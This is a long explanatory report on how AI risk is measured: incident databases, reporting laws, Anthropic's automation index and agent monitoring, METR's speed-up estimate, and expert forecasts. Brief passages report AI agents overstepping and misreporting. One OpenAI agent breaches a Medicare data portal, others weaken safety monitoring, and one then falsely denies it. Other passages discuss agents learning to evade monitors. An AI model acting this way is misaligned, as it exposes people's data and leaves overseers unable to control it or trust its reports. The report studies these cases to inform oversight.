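The count triples although the amount of harm hasn't changed. The count could also stay at 150 while true incidents tripled, if the combined chance of an incident being counted fell from 15% to 5%.

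*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and its entry in a database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must attribute it to AI, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Because the chances multiply, a small change at every filter can greatly change the share of incidents recorded. If each filter lets through 61% of the incidents that reach it, about 5% enter the database. If each lets through 73%, about 15% do.

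AIID's recent growth depends heavily on where its editors look. More than half of the 148 events added between May and July had happened before May, some of them years earlier. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people, because Atherton noticed fake videos around its election and then searched back through the local press. In the previous three months, Atherton had run similar searches of news from the rest of the Balkans. These searches improve the archive, but they also make its growth a poor measure of how fast harm is increasing.

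### How large is the bias?

Researchers agree that harm to people outside the English-speaking world is likely to be missing from these databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking individuals among the cases most likely to be included. In another public collection, AIAAIC, 46.9% of incidents came from the United States, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reaches AIID, and concludes that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often harm occurs.

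The direction of the bias over time is less clear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The paper's unmeasured judgement is that underreporting probably "heavily dominates", which would mean that true incidents have grown faster than AIID's count. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that greater media scrutiny explains part of the rise in the count.

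Epidemiologists have a method for estimating how many cases they missed, which compares two lists. Suppose that one database has 300 incidents, another has 100, and 30 are in both. The first has found 30% of the second's incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, the true total is:

300 × 100 ÷ 30 = 1,000

This method works only if the lists are independent. AIID and OECD both depend on the news, so both lack any incident that no journalist covered, and the estimate would be too low. It would still be useful as a minimum if the two used the same definition. Booth reports that Simon Mylius, who leads the MIT tracker, is working with AIID and others to adapt techniques from disease surveillance.

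### Incidents per use

Even a complete count of incidents would need to be compared with how much AI is used. If recorded incidents rose from 100 to 362 a year while AI use grew tenfold, incidents per use would fall by 64%, although the number of people harmed might more than triple. The rate is more useful for judging how safe AI is to use, and the total for judging the burden on society. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating AIID's counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

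*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to divide incidents by use and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. Its incident index combines the AI Incident Database (AIID) with other series, including the number of accounts Anthropic has banned. That number depends partly on how much Anthropic spends on finding misuse, so hiring more investigators would make incidents appear to rise.

A chart on the OECD's website shows that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention than before. But that share would also fall in a month with many stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if AI were no safer.

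Miles driven are an obvious denominator for robotaxi incidents. General-purpose AI has no equivalent, because a one-line question to a chatbot carries a very different risk from a day's work by an agent with access to a company's servers. Incident rates per user, per conversation and per completed task would each show a different trend.

### Adding up unequal harms

A plain count of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) gives equal weight to events of very different severity. The database has one entry for an alleged AI-enabled targeting system's part in a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, one for a system that skipped and misread graduates' names at a college in Arizona, and one for Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users.

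People disagree about how severe incidents are, which complicates the obvious solution of weighting incidents by severity. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot study, two experts rated each of ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several AI models agreed with the experts' later consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' initial agreement was low.

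Disagreements like these can dominate a weighted index. If a minor incident counts as 1 and a severe one as 100, then 50 minor incidents and one borderline case add up to 51 or 150, depending on how the rater classifies that case. Counting only severe incidents would avoid combining fatal accidents and misread names in one total, but the index would have far fewer events and so more random variation.

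One advantage of AI raters is that the same model can rate the incidents from every year, which makes its errors less likely to create a false trend in a long series. Changes in the news coverage it reads could still create one. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with an updated model and instructions.

### What companies must report

A legal duty to report could raise the chance of reporting and make it steadier. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of event:

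- someone gains access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

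The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, so the public may learn roughly how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report. The Act protects confidential information and doesn't require the AI Office to publish a running total.

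As Booth notes, only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the reporting thresholds in either place. A mandatory count might be more consistent than AIID's, but it would leave out most of what AIID records and could stay near zero for years.

### OpenAI's 19 cases

Voluntary disclosure can add incidents that no journalist would have found. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have investigated those months more thoroughly. It is impossible to tell which from the number of published cases.

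One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A count based on the government's records would have missed it for about three months. California's rules might not have covered it either, because a breach without death or injury would probably count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

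ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two more cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. This is closer to SB 53's fourth category, but the developer is the first to judge whether it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A ranking of companies by incidents would penalize this openness. A company that published 19 cases would look worse than one that had never searched for any, or had found 50 and published none. The police departments Donald Campbell described responded to a similar incentive by not recording complaints, which improved their clearance rates. Even without a ranking, large companies attract attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of firms registered with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, but warns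 that media-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

### What aviation keeps apart

Aviation has separate systems for learning from mistakes and for measuring safety. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report errors and near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names from the reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The number of reports isn't an accident rate, because it goes up when people trust the system more.

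Aviation counts accidents separately from the mistakes pilots report, so an airline that encourages its pilots to admit them doesn't make its accident rate look worse. Airlines must report accidents, official investigators examine them, and the industry publishes the number per flight. The International Air Transport Association reported 1.13 accidents per million flights for 2024.

AI regulators could copy the confidential channel fairly directly. Engineers might report more to a body that had no power to fine their employer, and that body could publish the lessons without ranking companies. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argued for an official UK reporting system, noting that authorities in aviation and medicine already collect and investigate incidents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, suggests that governments start with AI security incidents.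 That seems sensible, since a security breach is easier to define than most of the harms in AIID.

Aviation's accident rate is much harder to copy for AI. A flight is a clear unit, and a crash is hard to hide. The AI Incident Database contrasts aviation's clear definitions with the long debate over what artificial intelligence is. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never find out that it was synthetic. Accident rates could work for robotaxis and perhaps for some medical devices, where regulators can require companies to report both accidents and use.

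### Rare catastrophes and near misses

None of these improvements solves the main problem with counting catastrophes, which is that incidents are a lagging indicator. If an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly risk doubles to 4%, that chance is still 66%, so a government watching the count would most likely see zero in either case.

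Defenders of incident reporting reply that near misses are far more common than disasters and can give a warning. This works if there are enough near misses. With 100 near misses for every catastrophe, doubling the risk would raise the expected number from two a year to four, which could easily be chance. With 1,000, the expected number would rise from 20 to 40, which people would notice.

This assumes that the share of near misses people report stays constant, which AIID's history gives little reason to expect. It also assumes that near misses share causes with the catastrophe. Invented citations in legal filings are common in AIID but provide almost no evidence about biological weapons, whereas an agent that breaks into a government portal is at least some evidence about loss of control. Even when the causes are shared, more capable systems may fail less visibly. In connection with an investigation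 by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, Globaia quotes a doubt that there will be "such a clear warning shot before it's too late".

AIID also leaves out many events that could give early warning. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an event usually counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot. If a built-in safeguard stopped the robot, the event usually doesn't qualify. Failures that stay inside testing are normally excluded too. Those rules make sense for an archive of harm, but a series meant to give early warning would need to count the events that safeguards stopped, for example by tracking the rate at which a company blocks its own agents' actions.

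## Measures from inside the companies: how much AI research AI now does

Incident databases record problems only after they have happened in public. AI companies can observe a much earlier stage, because they know how much of the work on their next model is already done by their current models. The share of AI research and development that AI systems do is called AI R&D automation.

### Why automated research is a warning sign

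The worry is a feedback loop. As *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes it, a more capable model does more research work, which adds to the total research effort and so produces a still more capable model. New ideas also get harder to find, so the loop speeds up only if each round of gains outweighs that difficulty. If it does, some economic models predict that years of progress at today's pace could happen in months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Hospitals and governments would then have much less time to prepare for each new ability.

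Automation may also make research harder to supervise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review. They could also narrow it, because AI agents leave detailed logs and software can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept.

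Outsiders see little of the research that AI does inside companies, because it happens in private code and chat channels, often with unreleased models. Most public data come from benchmarks, which don't show whether a model can decide what is worth researching. Even well-informed outsiders can be far off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below the estimate METR reached after working inside Anthropic.

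### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's earlier public measure was the amount of code its engineers produced. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

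In September 2026, Anthropic published a task-based index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the narrowest level. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation.

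The grades come from a scale that Epoch AI proposed, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) through AI assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

By August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

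Chance matters little, because a simple random sample of 15,000 tasks would give a margin of error of less than one percentage point on the 26% figure. Mistakes by the grader, Claude, could matter much more. If Claude graded one in ten of the tasks that weren't AI-led as "AI-led" and made no opposite mistakes, the true share would be about 18%. Outsiders could measure this error by grading a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's grades.

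The work probably changed less suddenly than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests. A task counts as AI-led only once it crosses a threshold, so a modest improvement in many tasks just below it could raise the share quickly. China's count of blue-sky days also depended on a threshold and could jump in the same way. The share is also a poor measure of importance. If AI leads nine tasks out of ten and a person chooses the research direction in the tenth, that person may still determine most of the outcome.

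Keeping the series comparable will be difficult because the work changes. As Chan and colleagues note, people may spend more of their time checking AI's experiments as AI runs more of them. If Anthropic keeps July's task list, the index could approach 100% while its staff are busy with tasks that aren't on the list. If it draws a new sample each year, the index could stall even though AI is doing more. Statisticians face a similar choice with the basket of goods used to measure inflation, and they publish rules for updating it.

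Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has extrapolated the data and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. He thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone don't narrow the forecast much. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 51% in February 2027, whereas an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 92%.

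### Agents, blocked actions and safety compute

Anthropic published figures on its AI agents and its computing power alongside the index. It counted about 30,000 agents, which gives a sense of scale but isn't a reliable measure of how much work they do, because a company can give the same job to one agent or divide it among ten.

A monitoring system checks what agents are about to do and blocks or changes dangerous actions. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

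A lower blocking rate next year could mean that agents behave better, that they have learned to avoid the monitor, that the monitor has become more lenient, or that agents make many more harmless decisions. The figure shows that the monitor intervenes, but it doesn't include dangerous actions that the monitor misses. Anthropic could estimate those by planting known bad actions and counting how many the monitor fails to block.

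In one week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety research. Anthropic cautions that safety work usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't represent the company's overall effort. A single week is also a short sample. If safety research uses 6 units of compute out of 100 and a large training run doubles the other 94, safety's share falls to about 3% even though safety work hasn't been cut. The company also decides which projects count as safety, and some of them may also improve general capability.

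### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues proposed a much fuller set of 14 metrics in March 2026. Their recommendations to companies, governments and outside researchers include 11 of them, and some of these take much more effort to collect than others.

| Effort for a company | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Relatively straightforward | Tests of AI on research tasks; staff surveys; researcher headcount; how the company divides its compute; capital's share of R&D spending |
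| Feasible starting points for tracking oversight | AI use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
| Somewhat more | Incidents in which AI subverts controls |
| Much more | Randomised trials comparing humans and AI; retrospective reviews of how well oversight worked |

Outside researchers could start using public sources to estimate companies' headcount and how they divide their compute. Companies may consider four other metrics sensitive, including subversion incidents and AI use in high-stakes decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report these confidentially to governments, and that perhaps only industry-wide totals be published.

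They argue that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. Capital's share of spending, for example, should rise as AI replaces researchers, because money moves from salaries to computing, but it also rises when a company pays for a bigger training run. If headcount fell at the same time and researchers reported spending less of their day on experiments, automation would be a more convincing explanation.

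Some measures are more worrying in combination than alone. If a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI's research, it would need more oversight just as the work became less reliable. Anthropic's figures cover the extent of automation, part of its monitoring and the division of compute, but not how often AI's errors get past human reviewers. Chan and colleagues identify this as a gap in the existing data.

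### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does, and METR tried to measure how much this affects progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

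METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
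| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate 1.9 times the earlier one would mean Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, while 1.1 times would mean it hardly sped up. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

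Mowshowitz reports that including unreleased models also changed the estimate, raising it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone with only public data would therefore have seen a smaller acceleration, and seen it later.

The result is easy to overstate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits METR's qualification about well-specified tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work.

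### Did AI cause it?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably influenced the early part, in late 2025.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning rather than coding agents, and that OpenAI got the same benefit a year earlier. On Epoch's public index, each company has sped up once. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

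dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. On this reading there is still an acceleration, but it is smaller than METR's central estimate.

The coming year should help distinguish these explanations. A one-off improvement in training would leave Anthropic progressing at a faster but steady pace, while the feedback loop should keep increasing the pace as the models get better at research. For now, the public can't weigh METR's 80% against nostalgebraist's account, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI.

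### What a doubling means for researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see its unredacted version.

AI progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and compute matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's assumptions give a range of 4 to 9 times the labour. She then raises her estimate to about 10 times, because faster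 research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but such reports are weak evidence. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) also found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. If that is right, either Cotra's model is wrong or AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

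### A threshold at two

This measure is linked more directly to decisions than most of the candidates. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes an early-warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

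Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above twofold plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

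METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks the company already has.

A value just under a cut-off resembles the Chinese pollution readings, but one number can't prove manipulation, and Anthropic did give METR the figures that raised the question. The larger problem is that an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether a company is above or below two. The result also depends on whether the measure counts all progress or only AI's contribution. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it added 0.72, so the stricter rule of counting only AI's contribution would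 put the company at 1.72 instead of 1.9, further from the threshold.

### Anthropic grades its own work

Anthropic chose the tasks in the Automation Index, supplied the records and built the model that graded them. The World Bank's dependence on the governments it ranked helped to corrupt its Doing Business ranking, and in this case Anthropic is measuring itself. It could raise or lower the result by changing what counts as "leading" a task, changing the grader's instructions or sampling different records, and each change might be defensible.

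A company has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much of its research is automated. If it is selling shares, it may want to look far ahead. Tom's Hardware noted that an earlier set of unaudited figures, including the one about code, appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. But a high figure also brings a company closer to its own safety threshold and may attract regulators. An outsider therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the published figure is always too high or always too low.

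Using Claude as the grader makes the index easy to repeat, and the same version could regrade old records to keep the series consistent. But the grader may share blind spots with the model whose work it grades. Anthropic has also used Claude to review a whole risk report. It gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the August draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review took 24 minutes, and Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest.

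### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are a stronger check because they can examine raw data and question the staff who produced it. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is useful but overstates METR's authority, since METR works under an agreement with the company and lacks the legal powers of bank examiners.

METR took no payment for its assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR says other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have also given it access and tokens, so being unpaid doesn't make it fully independent. Its conclusions about Anthropic's threshold suggest that it was still willing to disagree with the company.

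The more serious limit is that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

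Redaction was a much smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about faster research is probably harder to release, because explaining how one company sped up could help its competitors do the same. If so, companies are likely to be most secretive when their research is speeding up the most.

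An auditor could still produce a useful series under these limits by publishing one estimate and its margin of error on fixed dates, using a method agreed in advance. The public would have to trust the auditor, much as it would with secret biology tests. Mowshowitz supports the more forceful step of having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could then see the evidence, but they would probably have to keep much of it secret too.

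## Clocks and probabilities: putting one number on the risk itself

Training compute, time horizons and automated research are proxies, and each needs an argument connecting it to harm. Some people skip that step and estimate the danger directly, either as a position on a clock or as the probability of a catastrophe.

### The Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947. A board of experts discusses nuclear weapons, climate change and newer dangers, including AI, then decides without a formula how close to midnight to set the hands. The artist who drew the first clock chose seven minutes because it looked right on the magazine's cover. The clock also stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended before anyone could reset it. In January 2026 the board moved it to 85 seconds to midnight,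 the closest it had ever been.

The Swiss business school IMD launched an AI version, the AI Safety Clock, in September 2024. IMD says it reflects how sophisticated AI is, how independently it operates, and how far it can act on the physical world. Regulation can move the hands back. A dashboard gathers material from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their judgement. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight, stood at 24 in February 2025 and 20 that September, and reached 18 in spring 2026.

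The meaning of a minute on this clock is unclear. The clock's creator wrote in Time that at 29 minutes we were "about halfway there", which makes sense if the countdown began an hour before midnight. On that reading, 18 minutes is 70% of the way. But midnight is only the point at which uncontrolled AI "could" do great harm, so nobody would know whether midnight had arrived.

A clock can also lead people to predict when it will reach midnight. IMD's clock moved 11 minutes closer in about a year and a half, and at that pace it would reach midnight in the second half of 2028. IMD rejects this use of its clock, comparing attempts to predict uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket.

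The reasons for a move are just as hard to separate. In explaining the 18-minute reading, IMD mentions four major models released within 25 days, the spread of AI agents in business, US government pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards, and the EU starting to enforce its AI law. An outsider can't tell how many minutes the EU's law added or how many the new models took away.

Both clocks get press coverage, but no study comparable to the research on embassy air monitors seems to have tested whether moving the hands changes what governments or companies do. The largest recent surge of attention to AI risk came from a researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of his posts had 24.1 million views within about two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*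 (2026). Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) credits such statements by current and former Anthropic employees with bringing "P(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, to wider public notice. Later that month, a poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, though a single poll can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind.

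### Fifty points in a week

Updating a measure more often doesn't necessarily make it more informative. The Bot Report's *Skynet-O-Meter* (2026) scores how nervous humanity should be about AI from 0 ("Chill") to 100 ("Judgment Day"), with a point on its graph for every hour. On 7 December 2026 it read 63, up 37 points in 24 hours. Over the previous seven days it had ranged from 26 to 76.

The danger from AI can't plausibly have more than doubled overnight. That morning's news included Anthropic's chief executive backing a global pause in AI development if China took part, and OpenAI's chief scientist calling for a stopping point. Both stories are important, but they are about what people said, and the models hadn't changed since the day before. The site's name suggests that it isn't meant entirely seriously, but people who looked on Sunday and people who looked on Monday would still have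 come away with opposite impressions.

NOAA's hourly CO2 readings also fluctuate, but its staff can identify the fluctuations that come from local air and exclude them. Nobody has a comparable rule for removing the effect of a busy news day from a measure of nervousness. Averaging over a month or a year would smooth the measure, but it would still depend on how much journalists write about AI.

### What forecasters expect

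A probability has a definite meaning, unlike a minute on a risk clock. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer a new set of questions every month. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting mostly geopolitical events.

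In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) within five years, counting only people alive at the start of that period. The experts also gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

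| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk by 2050 or 2100 is about five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. An expert's answer therefore depends heavily on how capable they expect AI to become, and the proxies are meant to track that capability.

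A second question was about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

### A seventyfold gap between two surveys

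Another survey published the same June produced much higher estimates. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 areas of risk, using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more in 18 of the areas. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). That is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for all AI catastrophes by the same year.

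Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The MIT survey counts any event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of privacy. LEAP's question about the smaller disaster has the same money threshold. Its experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% gives roughly 15%, which is within the range of the MIT answers. The comparison is loose because LEAP's event needs only 50 deaths, but it suggests that the two panels may not disagree much about the next five years.

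The answer format can also affect the estimates. The MIT panellists divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. People given such a list tend to assign some probability to every category, and an even split would give each level 20%. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% has to resist this tendency to report that figure.

The MIT figures are also means, while LEAP reports medians. If nine people answer 1% and one answers 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. A worried minority can therefore raise the headline figure when it is a mean, but may not show up at all when it is a median.

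The MIT panel also assumed "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, whereas LEAP's basic question let forecasters expect some. This probably explains less of the gap, because even when the MIT panel assumed practical, cost-effective measures, it still put five of the 24 areas above 10% and all of them above 5%.

Finally, the panels had different members. The MIT group came from 37 countries and included risk managers and staff of government AI safety institutes, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take such jobs, so the choice of experts partly determines the answer.

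That effect can be very large. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Participants spent 25 to 100 hours each on the project, so a lack of thought is unlikely to explain the gap.

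One person's estimates can vary nearly as much. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) said one of their estimates had varied between 0.2% and 20%, and considered using the geometric average of several attempts. The geometric average of those two numbers is 2% and the ordinary average is 10.1%, so the choice of average would change the answer fivefold without any new information about AI.

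The P(doom) figures in the press are even harder to compare. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. IMD lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance, without strict regulation, of human extinction within 30 years. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would mean at least 1.05% a year and Hinton's 0.35%. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

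### Forecasts by AI models

Expert panels are slow and their members get tired. On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts. The process runs every week (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

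The first readings, from 10 September, were mostly higher than those of the LEAP experts, who had answered similar questions in May and June.

| Event that kills at least 10% of humanity | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, within 12 months | 0.01% | Not asked |
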